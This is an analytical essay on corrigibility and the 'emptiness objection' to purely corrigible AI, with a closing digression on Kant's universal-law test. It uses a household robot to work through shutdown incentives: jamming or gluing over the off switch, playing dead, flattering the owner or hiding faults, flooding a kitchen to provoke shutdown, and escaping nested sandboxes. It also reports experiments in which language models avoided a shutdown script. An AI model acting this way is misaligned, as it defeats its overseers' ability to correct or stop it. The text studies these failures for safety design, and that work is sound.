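# Can an AI whose only goal is to accept correction decide what to do?

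## What it takes for a goal to guide action

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to be corrigible. A corrigible system tends to accept correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it, and doesn't obstruct them or manipulate them into leaving it alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in a workshop paper, *Corrigibility*. They reasoned that programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt, and so will need to fix it in a machine that may be able to stop them.

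In the 2015 paper, the AI has a task and is also meant to be corrigible. In some later work, corrigibility is the only thing the AI pursues for its own sake. Critics object that such an AI has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Judging that objection requires an account of how any goal guides action.

### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a household robot cleans, cooks and fetches things, and has an off switch. Its owner is its principal, meaning the person whose corrections it should accept. A corrigible robot lets her switch it off when it is scrubbing the wrong floor, and lets her change its software if it keeps doing so.

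An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. If a robot's terminal goal is clean rooms, charging its battery is an instrumental goal. Researchers often describe an agent with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is under that option.

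Suppose a robot's utility function gives one point for each clean room at the end of the day. The house has ten rooms, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the owner will switch the robot off at noon, when it has cleaned five. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. If it first jams the switch, which takes as long as cleaning one room, it can expect 9. It therefore jams the switch, because staying on lets it clean more rooms and not because it wishes to survive. A robot that cooks or counts floor tiles would face a similar calculation.

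Soares and colleagues hold that an agent with almost any utility function scores higher if it keeps operating, so it normally has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. It also has an incentive to prevent changes to its goals, since a cleaning robot reprogrammed to care about cooking will clean fewer rooms.

The general argument that agents will avoid shutdown has gaps, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out in three steps. First, for a wide range of goals and situations, self-preservation raises an agent's chances of reaching its goal. Second, agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Third, they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting. Unless we know the agent's goals and their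 weights, showing that survival helps with one goal tells us little about whether the agent will resist shutdown.

The experiments he reviews also had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when it added an explanation of how to comply to the instructions. Nothing important was at stake in the task. The incentive is easiest to establish for an agent with one simple goal, like the robot with its ten rooms.

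Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed will press it itself. The agent will leave the button alone only if it lacks a preference between the two. This is awkward for a designer, because preferences also motivate the robot to work.

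### The requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. In plain words:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
4. It builds successors and helper systems only if these also obey shutdown commands.
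5. Otherwise it pursues the goal that its programmers have specified.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) restates the list and calls the goal in the fifth requirement the "base goal", which is the task an agent pursues unless someone corrects it or shuts it down.

On an ordinary day, when nobody goes near the switch and the robot is not building other robots, it can meet the first four requirements equally well by washing the dishes, watering the plants or standing in the hall. Only the fifth requirement distinguishes between these, and it is doubtful whether the fifth is part of corrigibility. The essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that it only states that there is some goal to be made corrigible. The essay adds that an AI that never acts may be corrigible but is no help to anyone.

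An agent is purely corrigible if corrigibility is its only terminal goal, and impurely corrigible if it also has another, such as a base goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) defends the pure design. This design is attractive because, in the ten-rooms example, a robot that does not care about clean rooms for their own sake gains no points by jamming the switch. Soares and colleagues distrust the obvious alternative, which is to keep the cleaning goal and add penalties for misconduct. A penalty for deception leaves the incentive to deceive in place, so a capable agent will look for ways of misleading people that the penalty does not cover.

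### Ties, constraints and silence

A goal has action-guiding content when, together with the agent's beliefs, it ranks at least some of the options the agent ordinarily faces. It need not rank all of them. For example, a robot whose goal is clean rooms may have no preference about which room to clean first. Beliefs matter because the goal ranks a mop above a feather duster only if the robot believes the mop cleans better. The options must be ones the agent ordinarily faces because a goal that ranked options only on the rare occasions when someone tried to switch the robot off would not guide it the rest of the time.

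A goal can fail to guide action because all options tie. Suppose a robot's utility function gives ten points if a switch works at midnight and zero otherwise. If nothing the robot could do today affects the switch, every option has the same expected utility.

A goal can also lack content because it is only a constraint, a requirement that rules options out without ranking those that remain. "Do not jam the switch" rules out one of the robot's options and leaves thousands. Carey and Everitt (2023) give a formal example in *Human Control*, where an agent is obedient if, whenever the human requests shutdown, it shuts down with probability 1. A robot could meet this condition while switching itself off every morning, cleaning all day, or emptying the bookshelves onto the floor, provided it shuts down on request. A constraint differs from a tie because tied options have been compared and found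 equal, while a constraint involves no comparison of the permitted options. The difference is easily lost in practice. If a programmer turns the constraint into a utility function that assigns 1 to every permitted outcome and 0 to every forbidden one, all the options certain to lead to a permitted outcome tie.

Finally, the goal may refer to someone who has said nothing. "Do what the owner orders" tells a robot to put coffee first when the owner has ordered coffee, but gives the robot no way to rank its options when she has ordered nothing. Such a goal has borrowed content, which is guidance that comes from the principal's orders or wishes and changes when they change. If the goal refers to wishes instead of orders, it can still guide the robot when the owner is silent, because she still has wishes and the robot could act on any evidence it has about them. Added content is guidance from a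 task or value, such as a base goal, that designers give the agent besides corrigibility, and it does not depend on anyone saying anything.

### Picking and choosing

A robot can still act when all its options are tied. Philosophers have long discussed such ties, using al-Ghazali's example of a hungry man in front of two identical dates and Buridan's ass, which stands between two equal piles of hay. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes picking from choosing. As Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent and take one thing without a reason for taking that one. A review of Ullmann-Margalit's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that picking is more common than one might expect. People can pick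 between things that aren't identical if the known differences don't affect the things' value, or if they don't know the differences.

A machine can also pick among equally ranked actions. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. If several actions tie for the highest, a working program also needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the first action on its list. The robot may then water the plants. If the owner asks why it did that rather than something else, the only true answer is that watering came first on the list.

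The robot has no reason to take any of its options, including the null action of doing nothing, which ties with the rest. A shopper facing two identical cans of soup is in a different position, because she wants soup and so has a reason to take a can, though no reason to take one rather than the other. The robot's situation also differs from the hard cases discussed in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025), in which there are reasons for each option but comparing those reasons does not settle the choice.

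Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. Picking a can of soup is easy to justify because nothing of value depends on which can the shopper takes. Picking is harder to justify for the robot, because options that tie under its goal may differ a great deal for the people in the house. Watering the plants and letting the bath overflow rank equally as long as neither affects the owner's ability to correct the robot, so the robot could cause harm even without a reason to.

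### The emptiness objection

The emptiness objection is the claim that a commitment to accept correction ranks no ordinary options and so gives no reason to act. As an argument it runs:

1. A goal gives an agent a reason to take one option rather than another only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it ranks the one above the other.
2. A purely corrigible agent has a single terminal goal, which is to accept correction and shutdown and not to obstruct or manipulate them.
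3. The options an agent ordinarily faces do not differ in how well they serve that goal.
4. So the goal does not rank those options.
5. The agent has no other terminal goal that could rank them, and an instrumental goal takes its point from a terminal one.
6. So a purely corrigible agent ordinarily has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Giving the robot a base goal removes step 5 but makes the robot impurely corrigible, so the argument still holds for pure corrigibility. Defending pure corrigibility requires denying step 3 or giving the goal in step 2 a richer meaning.

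The 2015 paper gives some support to the richer meaning. Besides the five requirements, Soares and colleagues informally describe a corrigible agent as one that preferably assists with correction, and that tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. A robot that notices a frayed wire in its own switch therefore has a reason to tell its owner. If it must also keep her control as strong as possible, and not merely leave it intact, it may find something to do every day, but it may also find too much. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour no matter what could use up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it would shut down if asked. Such an agent would have plenty of guidance, but it could spend its time on these checks. Whether the objection succeeds thus depends a good deal on whether corrigibility is a constraint to respect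 or an aim to promote.

The emptiness objection is different from the complaint that a purely corrigible agent would be useless, though people sometimes confuse the two. An agent is useful if what it does helps others, and a goal can guide action without helping anyone. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) describes an AI whose goal is to be shut down and which presses its own off-button when given access to it. The goal clearly ranks the AI's options, but the AI does no useful work. Conversely, a robot that merely picks the first action on its list could be useful by luck, if that action happened to be the washing-up. An answer to the emptiness objection therefore has to show where the agent's reasons come from, not just list useful things it might do.

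### Three test situations

Three situations in the robot's house make it possible to compare proposals.

In the first case, the owner orders coffee. A corrigible robot clearly has to stop if she changes her mind while it is on its way to the kitchen, but it is less clear why it should set out. An order to begin something does not seem to be a correction, and staying still does not prevent her from correcting the robot. The test is whether the agent's goal ranks fetching the coffee above standing still, and by what steps.

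In the second case, the robot has no orders to guide it for an hour. Its owner is asleep and nobody is supervising it. The robot could do nothing, check its switch, tidy the kitchen or prepare for orders that might come later. Carey and Everitt propose a fuller condition for control, which adds two further demands to obedience, and they count its need for constant supervision as a drawback.

In the third case, the owner gives an order without foreseeing the harm it would do. She tells the robot to unplug a humming box in the cellar because the noise annoys her. The robot knows the box is the pump that keeps the groundwater out. It can unplug the pump, warn her first, or refuse. A goal of doing as she orders favours unplugging it at once. A goal of protecting the house favours refusing even if she hears the warning and insists, but the robot would then be overriding the person whose corrections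 it should accept. Warning her and then doing as she decides seems right for a corrigible robot, but its goal has to give it a reason to warn her as well as a reason to obey.

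## Agents that care only about the off switch

Suppose the household robot's only terminal goal is the rule "if the button is pressed, I am off". Coffee, clean rooms and the owner's approval matter to it only if they affect whether the rule holds. The rule covers less than corrigibility, which also involves accepting changes to one's software. But it is simple enough that we can calculate what the robot would do, and so check whether the goal gives it any reason to prefer one ordinary option to another.

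### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. If the robot leaves the button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner will press it during the day. The robot could fetch coffee, but it would then be moving about with a hot cup and would have a 1 per cent chance of failing to stop when she pressed the button. It could stand idle, which would lower that chance to 0.1 per cent. It could also shut itself down at once, or glue a steel plate over the button so that nobody can press it.

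The robot breaks the rule only if the owner presses the button and the robot stays on. If it fetches coffee, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the rule holds with probability 0.995. If it stands idle, the chance is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, so the rule holds with probability 0.9995. If it has already shut itself down, the rule is certain to hold. The rule is also certain to hold if nobody can press the button, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

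| Option | Chance that the rule holds | Rank if the robot maximises this chance | Passes a threshold of 0.99? | Still allowed after bans on interference and self-shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0.995 | Fourth | Yes | Yes |
| Stand idle | 0.9995 | Third | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down at once | 1 | Joint first | Yes | No |
| Block the button | 1 | Joint first | Yes | No |

### Maximising the rule

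If the robot's utility is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't, the chances in the table are its expected utilities. The robot therefore prefers standing idle to fetching coffee, and prefers shutting down or blocking the button to either. Ordinary options such as these differ in how well they serve the goal, contrary to the third step of the emptiness objection. The gap between coffee and idleness is less than half a percentage point, but an agent that maximises expected utility will act on any gap. Almost everything a household robot does carries some risk of delaying a shutdown, so the rule ranks almost all its activities by how little they interfere with stopping, which puts useful work near the bottom.

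Shutting down and blocking the off switch tie for the best score, so the robot's choice depends on which comes first on its list. It either turns itself off every morning or stops its owner from using the switch, even though its only goal is to obey that switch. More realistic numbers would break the tie without making the outcome more sensible. If the glue fails one time in a thousand and the robot otherwise stands idle, blocking scores 0.9999995, and the choice depends on whether the robot expects its own shutdown procedure to score higher or lower than that.

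The incentive to interfere also has milder forms. Suppose coffee makes the owner less likely to press the button, cutting the chance from 0.5 to 0.04. The rule then fails with probability 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, so fetching coffee scores 0.9996, slightly more than doing nothing. The robot looks helpful when it fetches coffee, but it does so to keep her from pressing the button, which is also why it would reach for the glue. Flattering her or hiding a fault from her would serve the same purpose.

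If the robot is certain that nobody will press the button, every option scores 1, so maximising the score gives it no basis for choosing. This is the only case where that happens, and the robot has a reason to bring it about.

A designer might instead score the robot by the chance that it is off given that somebody presses the button. Making coffee then scores 0.99, standing idle 0.999 and shutting down immediately 1, so the robot still prefers shutting down to standing idle, and standing idle to making coffee. Blocking the button permanently has no score, because the calculation would divide by zero, and calming the owner with coffee doesn't raise the score. But the robot could still disable the button for the few risky minutes when it handles the cup, so that presses happen only while it stands idle.

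Thorstad's distinction between unconditional and conditional preferences suggests another reading. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, which is an unconditional preference. Once he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers dropping it, which is a preference conditional on the request. On this reading, the rule means that once somebody has pressed the button, the robot prefers being off to being on. Because this preference only compares outcomes that follow a press, it gives the robot no reason to prevent a press or to shut down early, but also no reason to do anything else beforehand. The dog has something to drop because it also likes eating, whereas a robot with only the conditional preference has no other preference to act on.

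Thorstad uses the distinction to argue that many agents would comply with a shutdown request. A request is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and an agent that respects what people want will prefer a future in which it doesn't ignore them. These reasons apply only to an agent that cares about disasters or people's wishes. The robot with only the rule cares about neither, so it treats a request only as evidence that someone is going to press the off switch.

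### Treating the rule as a constraint

If maximising causes the problem, the designer could instead let the robot do anything with at least a 0.99 probability of keeping the rule. All four options meet that threshold, so the robot is as free to glue the plate over the button as it is to fetch coffee.

A stricter threshold makes things worse. At 0.999, the robot may no longer fetch coffee but may still take any of the other three actions. At 0.9999, it may only shut down or block. Since blocking scores higher than fetching coffee, no threshold can allow coffee and exclude blocking, so the designer has to forbid interference separately. For the robot to be useful, the designer must also forbid it from shutting itself down unasked.

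The 2015 requirements include both bans, one on preventing shutdown and one on encouraging it, and Thornley keeps both in his own statement of the problem. The essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* treats an incentive to manipulate the button, whether to get it pressed or to keep it from being pressed, as the main failure to avoid. Thorstad keeps only the ban on preventing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

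With both bans in force and a threshold of 0.99, the robot may fetch coffee or stand idle, but its goal gives it no reason to prefer either. The designer could restore a ranking by telling it to choose the remaining option with the highest score. The robot would then stand idle all day or do something even less useful, such as testing its stop circuit. If testing lowers the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, an hour of it scores 0.99995. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent might waste resources on checks like this, but under this robot's goal they are the best use of its time.

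The bans also need careful wording. Serving coffee that calms the owner changes the chance that the off switch is pressed, so a ban on anything that changes this chance would forbid serving it. A ban on acting in order to change the chance is closer to what the designer means, but she would need to know the robot's reasons to enforce it. Thornley, like Soares and colleagues, gives the agent another goal to pursue alongside the bans, whereas the robot here has no other goal.

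### Agents whose goal is to be off

An agent could instead have the goal of being off, whether or not anyone presses the switch. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe one such design from a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin and colleagues. The agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, which is permanent and has a reward of zero. If the robot loses one point for each hour it is on, an hour of cooking leaves it at −1, while switching off now leaves it at 0. Such an agent goes straight to shutdown if it can, provided it knows its environment and acts optimally. Gunter and colleagues consider it fairly safe but not very useful.

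Harms, who defends pure corrigibility with Potham, has imagined a similar agent called Sleepy-Bot. Its goal is to deactivate itself on the computer it is running on, and it doesn't care whether it stays deactivated. Even a superintelligent Sleepy-Bot might switch itself off without much effect on the rest of the world. Harms uses the example to show that a goal can remove the usual incentive to stay on and gather power, but he doesn't recommend building Sleepy-Bot. He expects such agents to be useless and thinks training could easily produce a slightly different, dangerous goal. He also worries that Sleepy-Bot might count every running copy as itself. Before switching itself off, it might then build a second AI to take over the universe and deactivate as many copies as possible.

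In "Shutdown-seeking AI", Goldstein and Robinson recommend building an AI whose only goal is to be shut down. Most attempts to choose a safe goal for an AI try to match its goals to ours. They point out that our deepest goals, such as human flourishing, are hard to define and hard to reach, and that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of them may seek power along the way. Shutdown is easier to define, for example as computing use below some threshold, and easier to reach, so the AI has less reason to use dangerous means. A goal this easy to reach would normally be of no use to anyone else, so they propose making the AI do something that benefits us before it can be shut down. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment".

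They also expect an AI that wants only to be shut down not to overdo things. An AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips never has a reason to stop, because even when it is 99.999 per cent sure of success, it can improve its chances by making more or counting again. An AI that succeeds in shutting down can do nothing further. It also cannot wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since anything that is still thinking knows that it is not off. The robot with the button rule has no such end point while it is on, since it can always run another test.

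Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that disempowers humanity before it first tries to get itself shut down, because it fears it won't get another chance if it fails. They reply that people might block this, so an ordinary attempt is more likely to succeed. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown may be more of a problem, because it could set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. Sleepy-Bot, which doesn't mind being woken, would have no such motive unless it also had another goal to return to.

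Making sure that training produces the right goal is harder. An AI that earns a reward for each press of a shutdown button may learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, so it disconnects the button and keeps pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related error, in which an agent treats progress towards a reward as if it were the reward. An agent that makes this error values steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

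An agent may also enter a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, as when the robot goes into standby and its owner thinks it is off. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". They start from an environment in which every policy within a certain margin of the best possible reward shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not play dead. If playing dead is possible, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down.

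### Getting work out of such an agent

The proposal relies on what Goldstein and Robinson call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the AI from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability. For example, people who fear that an AI will learn to hack could put its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it will break into the safe and switch itself off, so the arrangement also serves as a tripwire.

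*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea and distinguishes two ways to get work done. Designers can give the AI a secondary objective to pursue if it fails to shut down, or they can promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. The difference matters for the emptiness objection. A secondary objective adds content to the AI's goals, so the AI no longer cares only about being off. A promise leaves the AI with a single terminal goal and makes the work a means to it. The AI's guidance then comes from what the owner asks for in return for shutdown, which she can change whenever she likes.

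Conitzer proposes putting one sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, inside another. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability lets the AI out, and a simple off button lies just outside it. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for instance, designers could set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained the ability to open web pages could then reach its goal by opening that one.

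A robot might spend all its time trying to get out. Conitzer thinks that designers can avoid this by making escape either quick or practically impossible, so that the AI soon does better by giving up and turning to its task. This would also help with a slower danger, in which people come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then finally finds the way out. He also sketches a proof that the scheme prevents dangerous AI, under four assumptions about every dangerous level of capability:

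1. Some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all these assumptions hold, nobody builds the dangerous system, but Conitzer calls them strong. The second fails if capabilities jump, and the fourth requires restraint from people who could instead strengthen the inner sandbox and continue.

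The AI might also build helpers that do not share its goal, to finish the work faster. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the AI would face the same risk from badly designed helpers as we do from badly designed AI, so it would probably give them the safe goal of shutting down. This is only partly convincing because, although the AI has a reason to avoid helpers that would interfere with its own shutdown, nothing they do after it is off can affect its goal.

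### Provoking the owner

Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an agent that values shutdown will try to manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the household robot gets 1 point if it is off by midnight and 0 otherwise. The button is in a locked safe, and the owner has promised to open the safe once the robot has cooked dinner and washed up. The robot thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she will keep her promise. It has a 2 per cent chance of guessing the code, and a 30 per cent chance of being switched off anyway if it does nothing. The robot floods the kitchen, because that gives it a 99 per cent chance that she will run to the safe and switch it off.

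Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two worries: the AI's provocations may hurt people, which would make it unsafe, or people may keep switching it off, which would make it useless. They regard both as signs of a badly designed environment and suggest changing what misbehaviour achieves. After a flood, the owner could respond with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the robot barely on, with so little computing power that it can do almost nothing. If it stays that way past midnight, flooding scores 0 and the washing-up scores higher. They add that an AI's makers can also learn from its failures. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get switched off, they can switch it off and adjust the next version.

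These replies work best when the provocation is mild. Shutdown ends the harm but does not undo it, and a disturbing picture does much less harm than a flooded house. The slow shutdown also requires the owner to leave the robot partly on during an emergency. A robot that can cause damage serious enough to make her cut the power at once still achieves its goal. If she promised to switch it off at the first credible threat, threatening her would be its quickest way to get shut down, and she would get little work out of it.

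The tripwire doesn't reliably help either. Conitzer would give an AI that is skilled at understanding people an easy way out, such as a set of puzzles about what others are thinking that are easier than manipulating its users. That might catch a clever manipulator, but a robot doesn't need to understand people to flood a kitchen. It only needs to turn on a tap, which any robot that can wash up can do.

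Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design an effective environment, which they accept may be true for superintelligent agents. That standard seems too demanding, since anyone who wants to deploy such an AI needs some assurance that this particular environment works. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test how safely developers can build AI, and then deploying systems with other goals. The deployed systems would not try to provoke users into shutting them down, but they would also have no tripwire.

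### The three test situations

When the owner orders coffee, a robot that maximises the button rule has no reason to fetch it unless coffee makes a press less likely, and even then it would do better to shut itself down or block the button. If the rule is instead a constraint, the robot may fetch the coffee or ignore her. A shutdown-seeking robot presses its button if it can reach it. If it must earn access to the button, it has a reason to fetch the coffee, because doing so gets it switched off. If she changes her mind while it is on its way, it has a reason to stop only if she will still let it be switched off.

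During an hour when the owner is asleep and nobody else is watching, she is unlikely to press anything. If the robot maximises the rule, its options then score closer together but keep the same order, so it shuts down, or tests its circuit if the designer has forbidden shutting down. If the rule is a constraint, it doesn't determine what the robot does during the hour. The shutdown-seeking robot looks for a way into the safe. If it sees none, it could get ahead with work she has agreed to pay for or set off the smoke alarm to wake her.

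Neither goal has much to do with the house, as the humming box in the cellar shows. Under the button rule, the robot has no reason to warn the owner that the box is a pump, unless the water might reach its own electronics and stop it from responding to a press. Carey and Everitt's fuller condition for control comes closer to providing a reason. As Gunter and colleagues summarise it, the condition adds two demands: the agent must make sure it receives a shutdown command whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting down must never be harmful. An agent that meets the first demand has a reason to tell its owner about harm it is about to cause, but it needs a measure of harm, which the button rule does not contain. The shutdown-seeking robot unplugs the pump if it has to do that job to get access to its off switch. It has a further reason to keep quiet, because the owner might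 switch it off in anger over a flooded cellar.

### Two versions of the emptiness objection

The strict version of the objection is that the goal doesn't rank ordinary options at all. The button rule supports this version when it works as a constraint or as a conditional preference. A robot that maximises the rule is a counterexample, because it would rather stay idle than get coffee. This case supports a weaker version, in which the goal ranks ordinary options but gives no weight to the work people want done.

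The shutdown-seeking robot also supports only the weaker version. Its goal alone gives it no reason to make coffee either, but the owner controls access to the button, so she can make coffee a condition of pressing it. She has much less to offer the robot with the rule, which is already 99.95 per cent sure of success if it stands still. But the shutdown-seeking robot also has reason to do anything else that would get it switched off, including harming her, instead of the work she asks for.

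Neither robot is purely corrigible, so neither example settles how far a goal of accepting correction could guide a robot's choices. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their AI may resist people who try to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. A robot that maximises the button rule would likewise resist an update that made it slower to stop. A goal that covered correction as well as shutdown might let a robot rank more of its options, including what to tell its owner, since she cannot correct a fault that she doesn't know about.

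## Two older disputes: Kant's formal law and obedience to commands

If the button rule is only a constraint, the household robot may fetch coffee or ignore its owner, and its goal gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Philosophers have debated a similar problem for more than two hundred years. Immanuel Kant proposed a moral law that specifies no particular aim, and G.W.F. Hegel objected that no one could work out what to do from such a law. Legal philosophers have since asked how an order can guide a person who has no other reason to do the thing ordered. Both debates are relevant to corrigibility because a purely corrigible agent can get guidance only from its goal of accepting correction or from the people who correct it.

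### Kant's universal-law test

In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will make a false promise when I need money". To test a maxim, the person asks whether she could will that everyone act on it. If she could not will this without contradicting herself, she must not act on the maxim.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant reaches this test by separating a principle's matter from its form. The matter is whatever the person wants to bring about, such as wealth or happiness. Kant argues that no such aim can be the basis of a law for everyone, because different things make different people happy and the same person's wants change over time. Even if everyone wanted the same thing, their agreement would be a coincidence. Once we set these aims aside, only the form remains, which is the principle's fitness to serve as a law for everyone.

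A maxim can fail the test in two ways. Some maxims could not be universal laws. If everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow by making one. Other maxims could be universal laws, but a rational person could not will them to be. The usual Kantian example is never helping anyone.

Hegel attacks this law in a dense passage of his *Philosophy of Right*. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, finds three charges in it:

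1. Nobody can derive particular duties from the bare idea of doing one's duty for its own sake.
2. If somebody proposes a duty, the test cannot show whether it is a genuine one.
3. Immoral actions can pass the test.

### The deposit

Much of the dispute is about one of Kant's own examples. A man's maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. He is holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant asks whether the man could will a law that everyone may deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because people would stop leaving property with others on trust and there would be no deposits.

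Hegel objects that a world without deposits is consistent, and so is a world without property, or even one without human beings. If we have already decided that property should exist and that people should respect it, then theft conflicts with that decision. But then the duty not to steal comes from the decision, and Kant's test has only repeated it.

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that the contradiction is between the world without deposits and the man's own plan, not where Hegel looks for it. The man intends to get richer through a deposit, so he wills that deposits exist. If he also wills that everyone follow his maxim, he wills a world without deposits, where his plan cannot work. Korsgaard calls this a practical contradiction, meaning that if everyone used the action for that purpose, it would no longer achieve the purpose. The argument relies only on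 the man's purpose and Kant's principle that anyone who rationally wills an end also wills the necessary means. It does not assume that property is good or that everyone wants it.

On this reading the test works well against cheating, which succeeds only because most people don't do it. It works less well against violence, since killing somebody is effective however many other people do it. Korsgaard can still rule out murdering a rival to get a job, because the murderer wants to keep the job and could not be secure in it if everyone got jobs this way. But a man who kills for revenge wants only an immediate result, which he would get even in a world full of revenge killings. Korsgaard admits that it is hard to find a contradiction here.

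Kausar (2019), in *Hegel's Empty Formalism Critique*, argues that the test gives the right answers only if we build some content into it, whichever kind of contradiction we look for. This is true in a sense in the deposit case, but the content needn't be a moral assumption about property. Korsgaard takes it from the man's desire for money and his plan to get it.

### Where the maxims come from

This suggests a general defence of Kant. The test is for people who already have plans, which come from their desires. Kant writes that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy, because it has needs. He also accepts that all action aims at some end. So nobody has to derive a day's activities from the universal-law formula.

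*Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* makes this dependence explicit in its reading of the formula. A person must be able to will, without contradiction, both that the maxim be her own and that it be a universal law, so she needs a maxim of her own before she can apply the test.

Kantians who take this line can grant that the idea of duty alone yields no list of duties. They add that Kant never thought it did, since he held that any such list also requires knowledge of human beings. But they still need the test to sort good maxims from bad ones, and Hegel also disputes that it can. The man with the deposit could come to think of it as his own property. Keeping one's own property is consistent, so his new maxim passes.

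Freyenhagen argues this point with the example of a footballer who kicks a spectator for insulting him. Suppose the footballer describes his maxim so narrowly that it covers only a player with his shirt number, that spectator and that date. Everyone could adopt this maxim without changing anything, because only one person could act on it. Kantians reply that he must test the maxim he is really acting on. He would still have kicked the man if he had been wrong about the date, so the date is not part of his maxim.

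Requiring a maxim to be sincere does not solve every problem with the test. Black passengers who sat at the front of a bus in the segregated American South were protesting an injustice. If one of them had sincerely adopted the maxim "I will always sit at the front", the maxim would have failed the test, because a bus has too few front seats for everybody to sit there. The maxim "I will oppose unjust institutions by permissible means" does better, but it doesn't settle whether sitting at the front is a permissible means.

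The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that people must learn which features of a situation matter morally before they can use the test properly. Freyenhagen thinks this concession makes the test much less useful. People who have learned to notice these features may already know what to do. If they learned them from a society with bad practices, the test will not give them an independent way to criticise those practices. It may still help them weigh one feature against another or see through their own excuses.

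### Kant's other formulas

Defenders of Kant can also appeal to his formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity Kant means the capacity to reason and to govern oneself by reason. As Freyenhagen reconstructs the argument, anything of absolute worth is an end for every rational being. Only a good will has absolute worth, and nobody can have a good will without the capacity for self-government. So this capacity is an end for every rational being, whatever else it wants.

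The formula offers much more guidance than a test of consistency. Kantians combine it with general facts about people, such as that they are easily hurt and need one another's help, to derive duties to develop our own abilities and to promote other people's happiness. These duties can give someone a reason to act even if she had no plan to begin with. Hegelians answer that the duties are still too vague, since respect for another person required different behaviour in twelfth-century Japan than it does in Sweden today. Kantians regard this as applying one duty in different societies.

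Freyenhagen judges that the Hegelians narrowly win the dispute. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that the universal-law formula does not work as a procedure for deciding which acts are right. Even if both are right, the formula can still help somebody who already has a plan. The man with the deposit, for example, can use it to see that he is relying on other people's honesty while exempting himself.

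### How an order guides

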